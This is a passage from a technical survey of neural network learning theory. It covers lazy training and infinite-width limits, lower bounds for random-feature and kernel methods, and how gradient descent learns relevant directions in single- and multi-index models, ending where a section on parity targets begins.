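For networks with one hidden layer whose neurons' initial contributions average to zero, Chizat and colleagues found that training becomes lazy whenever sm tends to infinity with m. This agrees with the movement of 1/(sm) derived above. If s = 1/m, then sm stays at 1, and training instead approaches the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights changes.

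Large initial weights have the same effect as a large α, provided that the initial output stays bounded. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights in a network trained on the outputs of a teacher network with three neurons. In two dimensions, the neurons turned to the teacher's directions when the initial weights were small and barely moved when they were large. The training error fell nearly to zero in both cases. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it leveled off at the error of the linearized model. Convolutional networks for image classification also performed worse when made lazy.

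Lazy training is a stronger objection to the four-premise argument than the experiments with frozen weights. Gradient descent can change every weight and the network fits its training data, but with enough width its neurons still point in almost exactly their initial random directions.

### Two kinds of infinite-width limit

Yang and Hu asked which other scalings are possible. They considered networks of any depth in which the factor multiplying each layer's weights, the initial weight size, and the step size are each powers of the width. They excluded unstable choices, for which activities or outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and trivial ones, for which the function never changes. From the exponents they computed a number r such that training changes the last hidden layer's activities by order m^(−r).

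If r = 0, the network learns features in the limit. If r > 0, training in the limit is gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Every stable, nontrivial scaling belongs to exactly one of these two classes, so none has an intermediate limit in which, say, the kernel changes slightly. The common choices for one hidden layer are as follows.

| Output factor and initial readout weights | Step size | Movement of an inner weight vector | With 10,000 neurons | Limit |
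|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1/√m, weights of order 1 | order 1 | order 1/√m | 0.01 | kernel |
| Factor 1/m, weights of order 1 | order m | order 1 | 1 | feature learning |
| Factor 1/m, weights of order 1 | order 1 | order 1/m | 0.0001 | function does not change |
| No factor, weights of order 1/√m | order 1/m | order m^(−3/2) | 0.000001 | kernel |

The last row is the standard parametrization, which resembles the default in common software. The step size has to shrink like 1/m because a larger step on the readout would make the output grow without bound as m increases. The inner weights then hardly move, and the limit is a random-feature network in which only the readout learns. With two or more hidden layers, the last hidden layer changes by order 1/√m, which still vanishes as m grows.

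Yang and Hu also proposed the maximal update parametrization (μP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without diverging. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. In their image classification experiments, the largest usable step size shrank like 1/m under the standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

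The theorem requires the activation to be tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and the input dimension and the number of training steps must not grow with the width. Some nonlinearity is necessary, since a linear network in which only the first layer trains is in both classes. The limit on training time also matters. Other researchers found that a toy model trained with a large step size leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width.

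The theorem also establishes nothing about any particular finite width. Networks with standard settings do learn features in practice, as the face classifier did when glasses appeared in its weights, and Yang and Hu stress that their result does not contradict this. But the result implies that widening such a network indefinitely, with the step size that stability requires, eventually eliminates feature learning.

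They tested the consequences on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word by a vector so that related words have similar vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states looked essentially random. Under μP the two groups separated, more clearly as the width increased. The infinitely wide feature-learning network did best on word analogies, ahead of both the kernel limit and finite networks. The kernel limit was bound to fail at this kind of task because training does not change its hidden similarities, and the task reuses a hidden layer trained on a different problem.

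Their definition of feature learning requires only that the hidden representation change by a non-vanishing amount for some training data and some input, not that it change toward the directions on which the target depends. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that this difference matters in practice. They compared networks with their own neural tangent kernels. On multi-index targets, the networks' test error was orders of magnitude lower with more than about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks and kernels did about equally well up to about 10,000 examples.

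Göring and colleagues then measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training with true labels and with shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing useful about new images. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the amount of change did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones. They conclude that the strength of feature learning and the quality of the features are separate quantities. A network in the kernel limit keeps its random directions, but neurons that move a long way may still move in directions that don't help.

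### Do wider networks learn the same features?

If a feature-learning limit exists, networks that are wide enough should all end up with nearly the same hidden representation. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this on image and language tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained networks of increasing width under μP, mostly on data that each network saw only once, and used the widest to approximate the infinite-width limit.

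The width a network needed to have nearly the same loss as much wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, 128 channels per layer were enough for convolutional networks throughout training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they needed about 512 channels for four passes through the data. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

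The agreement extended to individual test inputs and to the hidden layers. As width grew, the similarities between hidden representations after training approached those of the widest network. So did the transformers' attention matrices, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. In the image networks, the inputs to the neurons of a late layer were normally distributed at the start. After training, their distribution was distinctly different and nearly the same at all large widths. In the mean-field theory, each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from a common distribution, so two wide networks can have different neurons but the same similarities between representations.

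On the harder tasks, the agreement broke down late in training, first for the narrowest networks. Part of the difference was random variation between starting points. This variation shrank in proportion to 1/m, and Vyas and colleagues could remove it by averaging the outputs of several networks. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also have a systematic error. When networks saw the same examples repeatedly, their test performance converged, but their training losses did not, even at the largest widths tested.

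These results support using the infinite-width limit as a model of real networks, at least early in training. They don't establish whether the features these networks share capture the directions the target depends on. Agreement between networks is only weak evidence that they do, because networks in the kernel limit also all have the same hidden similarities, which are those of a random layer.

### Universal features that are expensive to use

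Features stay fixed in the kernel limit because of the scaling, not universality. Some people argue that the network has nothing left to learn because its random features are universal from the start. The mean-field network is a counterexample. It can start from exactly the same random layer, with the same universal features, and its neurons still move by order 1.

The argument also assumes that universal features are good features. In the kernel limit, a network can only form linear combinations of its initial features. These combinations can approximate any continuous target, but they may need an impractical number of neurons or examples.

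Andrew Barron quantified this in 1993 for functions f on a bounded region that do not oscillate too much, meaning that ∫|ω||f̂(ω)| dω is at most a constant C, where f̂(ω) is the Fourier transform of f at frequency ω. For these functions, m neurons suited to the target achieve a mean squared error of order C²/m, with an exponent that does not depend on the input dimension d. If we instead choose m functions before seeing the target and adjust only their coefficients, the worst mean squared error over the same class is at least of order m^(−2/d).

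The exponent 2/d comes from counting waves. On the unit cube, the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of whole numbers, are uncorrelated with one another if we take only one of each pair k and −k. Suppose we rescale 2m of them to have mean square 1. Combinations of m fixed functions can account for at most m of the 2m units of mean square, so at least one wave has at least half of its mean square left as error. The number of vectors k of length up to L grows like L^d, so we can choose 2m different waves with |k| at most of order m^(1/d). Barron's condition allows a wave of frequency k an amplitude of order 1/|k|, which is at least of order m^(−1/d) for these waves. The mean squared error for at least one of them is therefore at least of order m^(−2/d).

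Halving the squared error requires twice as many adapted neurons, but by the lower bound it requires 2^(d/2) times as many fixed functions, which is infeasible in high dimensions. Each wave in the proof depends on x only through the projection k·x, so single-index targets are among the hard cases for fixed functions. The 1/√m rate for random features is consistent with this because it holds only for targets that suit the features' distribution.

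### One neuron that random features cannot match

Barron's lower bound is about the worst function in a large class. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a lower bound for a target that is a single neuron.

The argument begins with a linear target u·x, where u is a unit vector, and neurons w_j·x with random directions and no nonlinearity. A combination of m such neurons is a linear function whose direction lies in the span of the w_j. If m is at most d/2, u almost certainly has a large component outside this random subspace, and the mean squared error is at least ¼ for every choice of readout. A single neuron with direction u would fit the target exactly.

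Their main theorem concerns the target max(0, w*·x + b*) under standard Gaussian inputs. The features can be any functions of random projections of the input, including the outputs of deep networks with random weights, as long as their size is not exponential in d. For every direction of w*, and for a suitable bias b*, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires with high probability that

m · max_j |a_j| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

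where c is a positive constant. Either the number of neurons or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with the dimension.

The proof uses a periodic function ψ, shaped roughly like a sine wave and built by summing about 6d² ReLU neurons that share a direction. When w points in a random direction, a fixed feature has an exponentially small average correlation with ψ(w·x), so a combination of features with moderate readout weights can't approximate ψ(w·x). If such combinations could approximate every ReLU neuron in ψ, their sum would approximate ψ, so they must fail for at least one neuron. The result extends to every direction of w* because neither the Gaussian inputs nor the random projections favor any direction.

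The theorem's scope is limited because it assumes that w* has length d³. In 1000 dimensions, the target's typical values are then of order a billion or more, so a mean squared error of 1/50 is an extremely strict requirement. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the limit on the readout weights is unnecessary, but their proof depends on it. They point out that gradient-based methods easily learn a single ReLU neuron from Gaussian inputs, so an account of training that keeps the features fixed cannot explain even this simple case.

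### The degree of the target sets the price

For a target whose weight vector has unit length, the numbers of neurons and examples needed with random directions are polynomial in d. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) determined the exponents separately for neurons and examples, with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius √d and d tending to infinity.

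Suppose first that data are unlimited and that the number of random neurons lies between d^(p+δ) and d^(p+1−δ), where p is a whole number and δ is a small positive constant. A random-feature network then fits the part of the target with degree at most p and misses the rest. The linearized network, whose inner weights also contribute features, fits up to degree p + 1 with the same number of neurons because it has about d times as many parameters. The two networks do equally well when they have the same number of parameters.

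Now suppose the width is infinite and the number of examples n is in the same range. Kernel ridge regression then fits the part of degree at most p, as it does on binary inputs, and no method based on a kernel that treats all directions alike can fit more. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, started from independent Gaussian weights, treats all directions alike, so this lower bound also covers deep networks in the kernel limit. The positive results also require the activation or kernel to have a nonzero component at every degree up to the one in question. ReLU without biases fails this condition because it is the sum of a linear function and an even function.

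The exponents again come from the number of polynomials of each degree, because a kernel that treats all directions alike must distinguish among all of them. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, which has only a degree-three part, such a kernel does no better than predicting a constant until the number of examples n reaches about d³. In 1000 dimensions this is a billion examples, ignoring constant factors. A cubic target of the same kind that depends on all 1000 coordinates requires a number of examples of the same order, so depending on only one direction does not make the target easier for the kernel to learn.

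Ghorbani and colleagues isolated the effect of the directions in a simulation whose target was the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates, in 30 and in 50 dimensions. The linearized network with random directions did no better than a constant. When they instead drew each neuron's direction at random from the coordinate axes, kept it fixed, and trained only the readout, the error was much smaller. The researchers had used their knowledge of the target to choose these axes, so training did not have to find them.

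For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a single neuron can learn a target σ(w*·x) with an error of order (d log d)/n once the number of examples, n, exceeds a constant times d log d. The kernel's error for a non-polynomial σ stays above zero when n is any fixed power of d. The comparison favors gradient descent, because the trained neuron has the same activation as the target and σ must meet some technical conditions. They knew of no general result showing that gradient descent finds the directions of a multi-index target, though they expected it to do so for some link functions.

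### What adaptive directions could achieve

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares fixed and adaptive directions by changing only the measure of network size. It allows infinitely many neurons, with inner weights and biases scaled to a common length, and considers two penalties on the readout weights. The first is the sum of their absolute values. The smallest such sum among networks that represent a given function is that function's variation norm. The second penalty sums the squares of the weights relative to a uniform distribution over all neurons, and corresponds to a kernel method with random features.

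Concentrating the readout weight on a smaller fraction of neurons increases the squared penalty but not the absolute-value penalty. Suppose we spread a total readout weight of 1 evenly over a fraction q of all neurons. The density is then 1/q on that fraction and zero elsewhere. The absolute values add up to 1 for every q, while the squares add up to q · (1/q)² = 1/q, which grows without bound as q shrinks. Neurons that lie exactly in the central subspace are a vanishing fraction of all neurons, so using only them can make the squared penalty infinite without increasing the absolute-value penalty. A single ReLU neuron has a variation norm of at most 1, but its kernel norm is generally infinite.

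Bach then bounded the expected error on new data, in excess of the best possible, for the function that minimizes the training error subject to a suitable limit on the variation norm. Inputs and target are bounded, the activation is ReLU, and neither the target nor the loss changes too steeply. If the target depends on r unknown directions, the bound is of order

√d · n^(−1/(r+3)) · log n.

Without such structure, the exponent is 1/(d + 3). For a single-index target, halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many examples, apart from the logarithm, while for a general target in 1000 dimensions it takes about 2¹⁰⁰³ times as many. With the kernel penalty, the bound keeps the exponent 1/(d + 3) even when the target depends on one direction. (These are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves prove that the kernel does worse. The lower bounds of Ghorbani and colleagues supply that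 half of the comparison for inputs on a sphere.)

Unlimited width does no harm in this analysis, because the best solution needs at most n neurons, one for each training example. The penalty is also close to weight decay, which practitioners use. For a ReLU neuron, a_j² + ‖w_j‖² is at least 2|a_j|‖w_j‖, and rescaling the neuron can make the two equal without changing its function. Penalizing all squared weights therefore acts like penalizing the absolute values of the readout weights once each neuron's input weights are scaled to unit length.

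However, Bach assumes that we can find the minimizer. One natural algorithm adds neurons one at a time, and each step requires finding the direction that most improves the fit. For ReLU neurons this search is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all data. Bach left open whether any polynomial-time method preserves his bounds. The hardness result is about worst-case data, so gradient descent may still find the directions efficiently when the inputs are Gaussian.

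## How gradient descent finds the directions

A scaling that lets neurons move does not by itself determine where they go. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with 5,120 neurons on a target made of two ReLU neurons in 512 dimensions, until the training loss fell below 0.001. The neurons lined up with the target's two directions under the mean-field scaling but barely moved under the 1/√m scaling. A short calculation explains the alignment for Gaussian inputs.

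### A relevant vector plus a multiple of the neuron

Suppose the network's output starts at zero, for instance because its neurons come in pairs with equal inner weights and opposite readout weights. The error at x is then −f*(x). With unlimited data, a gradient step of size η on the squared error adds 2ηa_j g_j to the inner weights w_j, where

g_j = E[f*(x) σ′(w_j·x) x].

(We leave out the biases for now.) Stein's lemma turns this average into something easier to read. For standard Gaussian x and any smooth function F that doesn't grow too fast,

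E[F(x) x] = E[∇F(x)].

In one dimension this is integration by parts. The Gaussian density p(t) has derivative −t p(t), so the integral of F(t) t p(t) equals the integral of F′(t) p(t). Setting F(x) = f*(x) σ′(w_j·x) and applying the product rule gives

g_j = E[σ′(w_j·x) ∇f*(x)] + E[f*(x) σ″(w_j·x)] w_j.

The target's gradient lies in the central subspace at every x, so the first term lies there too. The second term is a multiple of the neuron's own vector, w_j. The step therefore adds a relevant vector to w_j and can only rescale the irrelevant component of w_j. Approximating ReLU with smooth functions shows that the formula also holds for ReLU.

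For the target x₁² − 1, ReLU neurons and a unit vector w with first coordinate w₁, both averages have closed forms:

g = (2w₁e₁ − w₁²w)/√(2π),

where e₁ is the unit vector along the first axis. In 10,000 dimensions a typical w₁ is 0.01, so the relevant term has length 0.008 and the multiple of w has length 0.00004. A step with 2ηa = 125 adds almost exactly e₁ to w and raises the overlap from 0.01 to about 0.71. What keeps it from reaching 1 is the initial random vector, which the step leaves almost unchanged.

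### What weight decay removes

Weight decay, here the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖², shrinks every inner weight by a fixed fraction at each step. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) sets λ to 1/η for the first step, so the decay cancels the initial weights exactly and leaves only 2ηa_j g_j. In the example above, the new weight vector lies within 0.3 degrees of the first axis.

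Ordinary weight decay is much weaker and acts over many steps, during which the output is no longer zero. The calculation still works, because the output depends on x only through the projections w_j·x. Stein's lemma then gives a combination of relevant directions and the neurons' own vectors. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, proved that with unlimited data the gradient of the penalized loss always has the form

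(A + λI)W + BU,

where the matrices A and B depend on the current weights. Let W_⊥ be the irrelevant part of W. The rows of BU are all relevant, so a step of size η multiplies W_⊥ by I − η(A + λI) and adds nothing to it. If λ is large enough to make A + λI positive definite and the step size is small enough, W_⊥ shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

The same paper extends the result to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses one new example per step. After T examples, the root-mean-square length of the neurons' irrelevant components is at most of order √(d/T), and this bound does not grow with the width. In a simulation with 1,000 ReLU neurons, two input dimensions and one relevant direction, the neurons converged to the relevant line with weight decay but not without it.

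The theorem covers only the irrelevant part of the weights. A network whose inner weights are all zero therefore satisfies it, and too strong a penalty brings the weights close to zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty strength λ generally has to be large.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, removed this requirement by training the biases too. The hidden neurons receive W_⊥x + b plus a relevant part, and for Gaussian inputs W_⊥x is independent of everything the target depends on. It acts as random noise added to the biases. Averaging over the relevant inputs, we can write the loss as

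E[G(W_⊥x + b)] + λ‖W_⊥‖²

for some function G. By Stein's lemma, its derivative with respect to W_⊥ is (K + 2λI)W_⊥, where K is the average matrix of second derivatives of G. But K is also the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to b, so at a local minimum it has no negative eigenvalues. Then K + 2λI is invertible for every positive λ, however small, and the derivative can vanish only if W_⊥ = 0.

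The simplest example has a constant target of 1 and one input. A single neuron with its bias fixed at zero can get close to the target only by varying with the input, so only a strong penalty drives its weight to zero. With a trainable bias, the neuron can output 1 with no weight on the input. The result holds for networks of any depth with all layers trained together, provided the loss is smooth and training gets close enough to a point with no downhill direction and no appreciable downward curvature. It explains why irrelevant components disappear by the end of training. How quickly the relevant components grow depends on the target.

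### The information exponent

With n examples instead of unlimited data, the average that defines g_j carries random noise, and the relevant component has to stand out from it. Hermite polynomials make its size easy to calculate. The first few are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

Each is a power of z, corrected so that it is uncorrelated with all lower powers when z is standard normal. Dividing He_k by √(k!) gives a polynomial H_k with mean square 1. Now let u be the only relevant direction, w a unit vector, and ρ = w·u their overlap. Then

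E[H_j(w·x) H_k(u·x)] = ρ^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

Write the link function as Σ_k α_k H_k and the activation as Σ_k β_k H_k. The correlation between the neuron and the target is

E[σ(w·x) f*(x)] = Σ_k α_k β_k ρ^k,

where the constant term k = 0 does not depend on w. While the network's output is small, gradient descent turns a neuron with a positive readout weight so as to increase this correlation. The force toward u is therefore the slope Σ_k k α_k β_k ρ^(k−1). Near ρ = 0, the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient dominates.

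The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the link function has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced it in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and proved how the number of examples needed depends on it. They studied a single neuron whose activation equals the link function, kept its weight vector at unit length, and used each example for only one step (online SGD). The table gives the signal at the typical starting overlap of 1/√d for d = 10,000, omitting constant factors.

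| Information exponent k | Example of a link function | Signal, ρ^(k−1) at ρ = 0.01 | Examples that online SGD needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 1 | order d |
| 2 | z² | 0.01 | between order d log d and d (log d)² |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.0001 | order d², up to logarithms |

For k ≥ 3, online SGD succeeds with on the order of d^(k−1) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bounds show that it can't succeed with substantially fewer.

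We can recover these exponents with a rough calculation. Each step of size δ/d raises the overlap ρ by about (δ/d)ρ^(k−1). For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate. For k = 2, it grows in proportion to its current value, so every doubling takes equally long and the total time gains a factor of log d. For larger k, early growth is so slow that escaping from ρ = 1/√d takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. The noise from individual examples adds up to about δ√T/d after T steps. It must not exceed the initial overlap 1/√d, so δ can be at most √(d/T). Substituting the largest allowed δ into T = d^(k/2)/δ gives T = d^(k−1).

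The exponent depends little on how complicated the link function looks. The cube z³ equals He₃(z) + 3He₁(z), so online SGD can find the direction from the linear part. Subtracting 3z removes that part and raises the number of examples SGD needs from about d to about d². A kernel that treats all directions alike does worse, needing about d³ examples for either function.

When k is 2 or more, gradient descent uses nearly all its examples to move away from near-zero overlap. It then needs only on the order of d more to bring the overlap close to 1. In a 3,000-dimensional demonstration by Ben Arous and colleagues, a neuron that started with an overlap of 0.5 learned both z² and z³ − 3z rapidly. For random starts, they allowed 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z.

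When the activation differs from the link function, the product α_kβ_k can be negative for the leading term. A neuron with a positive readout weight then moves back toward zero overlap and never finds the direction. Later terms can also stop a neuron partway. In one example, the best achievable overlap is 1/√2, so the neuron settles 45 degrees from the target's direction. If β_k = 0, the neuron gets no signal from the degree-k part. ReLU neurons without biases have this problem at every odd degree from three upward.

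Width helps ensure that some neurons have readout weights with the sign that suits the target, since about half do when the signs are random. But width is a poor substitute for a strong signal. In 10,000 dimensions, a random neuron has an overlap of about 0.01 with the target direction, and a network would need on the order of 10²³ neurons to have one with an overlap of 0.1 by chance.

### One step on a large batch

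Instead of many small steps, we can average over a large batch of examples and take a single step. Ba and colleagues analyzed this when the numbers of examples, dimensions and neurons all grow in proportion. The slope σ′(w_j·x) consists of its average μ₁ and a fluctuation around it. If we keep only the average,

g_j ≈ μ₁ E[f*(x) x],

which is the same vector for every neuron. The step therefore changes W by approximately a rank-one matrix. Each neuron moves along the linear part of the target, by an amount proportional to its readout weight.

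Whether this change is visible in the weights depends on its size θ compared with the random initial matrix. In the limit of many examples per dimension, the squared cosine between the top eigenvector of WᵀW and the direction of the linear part tends to

(θ⁴ − m/d)/(θ²(θ² + 1))

when θ⁴ exceeds m/d, and to zero otherwise. For θ = 2, the angle is 30 degrees if the network has as many neurons as inputs and 57 degrees if it has ten times as many. From sixteen times as many neurons onward, the eigenvector contains no information about the target. At a fixed θ, then, a wider network hides the direction better, because its random initial matrix is larger.

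Ba and colleagues then froze the inner weights and fitted the readout by ridge regression on new examples. After this moderate step, the fit was better than with random features but could not beat the best linear function of the input. The advantage over random features vanished as m/d grew. A larger step, scaled in proportion to √m as in the maximal update parametrization, moves a typical neuron's weight vector by about its own length. With this step, the network outperformed every kernel in their comparison for some combinations of activation and link function. When both were the error function, the network's prediction error fell to zero as n/d grew. The researchers expect most targets to need more than one step.

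A rank-one change can reveal only one direction. Damian and colleagues therefore subtracted the linear part from the labels before training, which exposes the next term of the gradient. For a ReLU neuron of unit length,

g_j = Hw_j/√(2π) + terms of order 1/d,

where H = E[∇²f*(x)] is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target, its average Hessian. For any vector w, Hw lies in the central subspace, because the target doesn't curve in irrelevant directions. For x₁x₂, H swaps the first two coordinates and deletes the rest, so a neuron with weights (w₁, w₂, w₃, …) receives the push (w₂, w₁, 0, …). Different neurons start with different coordinates and get pushes in different directions, which together span the plane.

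This works only if H has rank r. For the target x₁x₂ + x₃³ − 3x₃, the average Hessian is zero along the third axis, so the step finds only the plane spanned by the first two axes.

The signal Hw_j has length of order 1/√d. Averaging over n examples leaves noise of order √(d/n), since each input has length about √d, so the signal exceeds the noise once n is greater than about d². Dandi and colleagues proved a general version of this result for one large gradient step. If ℓ is the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion, not counting the constant, a batch of order d^ℓ is sufficient to give the neurons a substantial component in the central subspace. With a batch smaller by some power of d, only a vanishing fraction of each neuron's squared length lies in that subspace.

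They also proved that the step finds only the directions that the degree-ℓ part of the target depends on. If the target has a linear part, a single step finds only one direction, however large the batch is, which is why Damian and colleagues had to subtract the linear part. In simulations with 40 neurons and two relevant directions, all the neurons aligned along a single line when the link was He₁. When the link was He₂ and the batch had d² examples, they spread out over the plane spanned by the two directions.

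When ℓ is at least 3, one large step thus needs d^ℓ examples where online SGD needs about d^(ℓ−1), but computers can process the whole batch in parallel. At degree two, the requirement of d² examples comes from taking only one step. The matrix that averages y xxᵀ over the examples (after removing the constant part of y) estimates H with an error of order √(d/n) when the labels are bounded, so order d examples are enough for its leading eigenvectors to align with those of H. A single step multiplies a random vector by this matrix once, while repeated steps act like repeated multiplication and amplify the leading eigenvectors. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that such a spectral step recovers the subspace from order d examples for bounded link functions with an information exponent of at most 2.

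### Fitting the link function

Once the inner weights lie in the central subspace, the hidden neurons depend on x only through the projections z = Ux, so fitting the readout is like fitting a random-feature network with r inputs instead of d. Most of the proofs analyze a two-stage procedure that first trains the inner weights with the readout fixed, then draws new random biases and fits the readout. The new biases are essential when r = 1, because the neurons' weight vectors then all lie on the same line and only their thresholds can make the neurons differ usefully.

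Width matters mainly in this second stage. For a polynomial target of degree p whose average Hessian has rank r and is well conditioned, Damian and colleagues bounded the average absolute error, beyond the label noise, by terms of order

√(dr^p/n), √(r^p/m) and n^(−1/4),

provided that n is at least of order d²r. The number of neurons has to exceed r^p, which doesn't involve the input dimension. With two relevant directions and degree four, r^p is 16. At d = 1000, the first stage needs about two million examples, while a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴, or a trillion. (Both figures leave out constant factors.) The extra d in the first term comes from using the same examples in both stages, and fresh examples for the readout remove it.

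Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtained a similar result for one relevant direction and a monotone link function. They trained the inner weights with online SGD and weight decay, then fitted the readout on the same examples. The excess error is of order √(d/T) + √(1/m) up to logarithms, even for polynomials of high odd degree. A monotone function has a linear part, so its information exponent is 1.

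Damian and colleagues tested the two-stage method on a target that depends on one direction in ten dimensions. Half of the target's variance came from He₂ and half from He₄. The network reached almost zero excess error even with 100 neurons, while random features and the linearized network learned only the He₂ half. The trained network found the direction from the He₂ part, and its readout could then fit both parts.

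They also froze the trained hidden layer and fitted a new readout to He₃, a different function of the same direction. After training on enough examples of the first target, the network needed only a few examples of the second, and in theory that number does not depend on d. A layer that had kept its random directions would have needed about d³ examples, so this is evidence that the hidden layer itself had learned the direction.

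Dandi and colleagues proved that if the first stage finds only some of the directions, a network with a fixed number of neurons and bounded readout weights can't fit anything that depends on the others. Its error is at least the variance that remains in the target once the learned projections are known. A network whose width grows with d can do more, because its random components still work as random features. In their 256-dimensional experiment, one large step found only the first axis for both z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃. The network then fit much of z₁z₂ but not z₂z₃.

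For any fixed value of z₁, the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, so order d random features are enough to fit it, whereas z₂z₃ would require order d². Even after feature learning, then, a wide network can fit a function that depends on z₂ although its neurons have not aligned with the z₂ axis.

### Changing the training and the inputs

These proofs train the two layers separately and often use fresh examples at each stage, whereas practitioners usually train all the weights together on the same data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn when they start from very small weights. While the neurons are still small, they turn slowly toward a useful direction. Then one of them grows quickly, and the loss drops sharply before levelling off again. The network still finds a direction before fitting the target along it, but it does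 this one feature at a time instead of once for the whole layer. The paper proves that this description becomes exact for a simple class of linear networks as the initial weights shrink to zero.

The number of examples needed is more sensitive to the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues proved that about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for generic multi-index targets, but only if gradient descent updates the inner weights for more than a constant number of steps. Reusing examples also changes what gradient descent can find, and Montanari and Wang study the thresholds when it trains repeatedly on one dataset.

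Correlated inputs change the derivation itself. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Q, Stein's lemma becomes E[F(x) x] = Q E[∇F(x)], so the first gradient is

g_j = Q(relevant vector + multiple of w_j).

The factor Q can turn the relevant vector out of the central subspace. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the target is x₁. Then the average of f*(x)x is (1, 0.5, 0, …), which lies 27 degrees from the first axis. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of Q, a form of preconditioning, removes this error.

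Gradient descent can have more trouble finding the relevant direction when the inputs vary most along it. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, studied inputs with covariance (I + κuuᵀ)/(1 + κ), whose variance is 1 along the relevant direction u and 1/(1 + κ) along every direction perpendicular to it. They trained a ReLU neuron, with its weight vector fixed at unit length, on the squared error with unlimited data. For information exponents above 2 and a range of moderate κ, the neuron's overlap with u stayed of order 1/√d however long training continued, even though the unlabeled inputs alone reveal u.

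The squared error contains the term ½E[σ(w·x)²]. For isotropic inputs it is the same for every unit vector, so the earlier derivation could ignore it. Here it equals

¼(1 + κρ²)/(1 + κ),

which grows with the overlap and pushes the neuron away from u. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the slope of this term is 0.0025. For an information exponent of 4, the pull toward u is only of order one millionth.

Dividing w·x by its standard deviation makes the term constant again. This is similar to batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to neurons during training. The structure of the inputs now helps, because the relevant overlap is the correlation between w·x and u·x. In 10,000 dimensions with κ = 100, a typical random neuron starts with a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.01. If preconditioning is also used, the number of examples needed for an exponent of 4 falls from about 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰, ignoring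 constants and logarithms. As κ approaches d, the number needed becomes nearly linear in d for any exponent.

The benefit of the spike in variance depends on how well the high-variance direction aligns with the target. If their overlap is d^(−r₁), the spike gives no advantage when κ is below d^(r₁).

Normalization is not always necessary. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, proved weak recovery for plain SGD on one ReLU neuron with general Gaussian covariances. They let the length of the weight vector vary and used the loss 1 − yf(x), which has no squared-output term and so avoids the repulsion. In the sample count, an effective dimension replaces the input dimension d. It equals the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along the relevant direction. If the coordinates have variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000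 and the target depends on the first, the effective dimension is about 10. The theorem requires the variance along the relevant direction to stay above a constant as d grows, so it doesn't cover a target that depends on a direction in which the inputs hardly vary.

These results all assume Gaussian inputs. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that theirs extends to many other distributions, because a projection that averages over many coordinates is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. This argument would fail for a target that depends on only a few coordinates, because the distribution of its projections would still depend on the distribution of those coordinates. The kernel theorem for binary inputs required a similar condition on how the relevant directions spread over the coordinates.

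## Directions that gradient descent finds late or not at all

A small network can represent some targets exactly, and very few examples are enough in principle to learn them, yet gradient descent takes extremely long to find the inputs they depend on. The standard example is parity. Let each of the d input coordinates be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the target be the product of k of them, such as x₁x₂x₃ for k = 3. This product is 1 if an even number of the three coordinates equal −1, and −1 otherwise. The learning algorithm has to find those three coordinates from the examples.

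A tiny network computes this target. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and for all four values

x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1).

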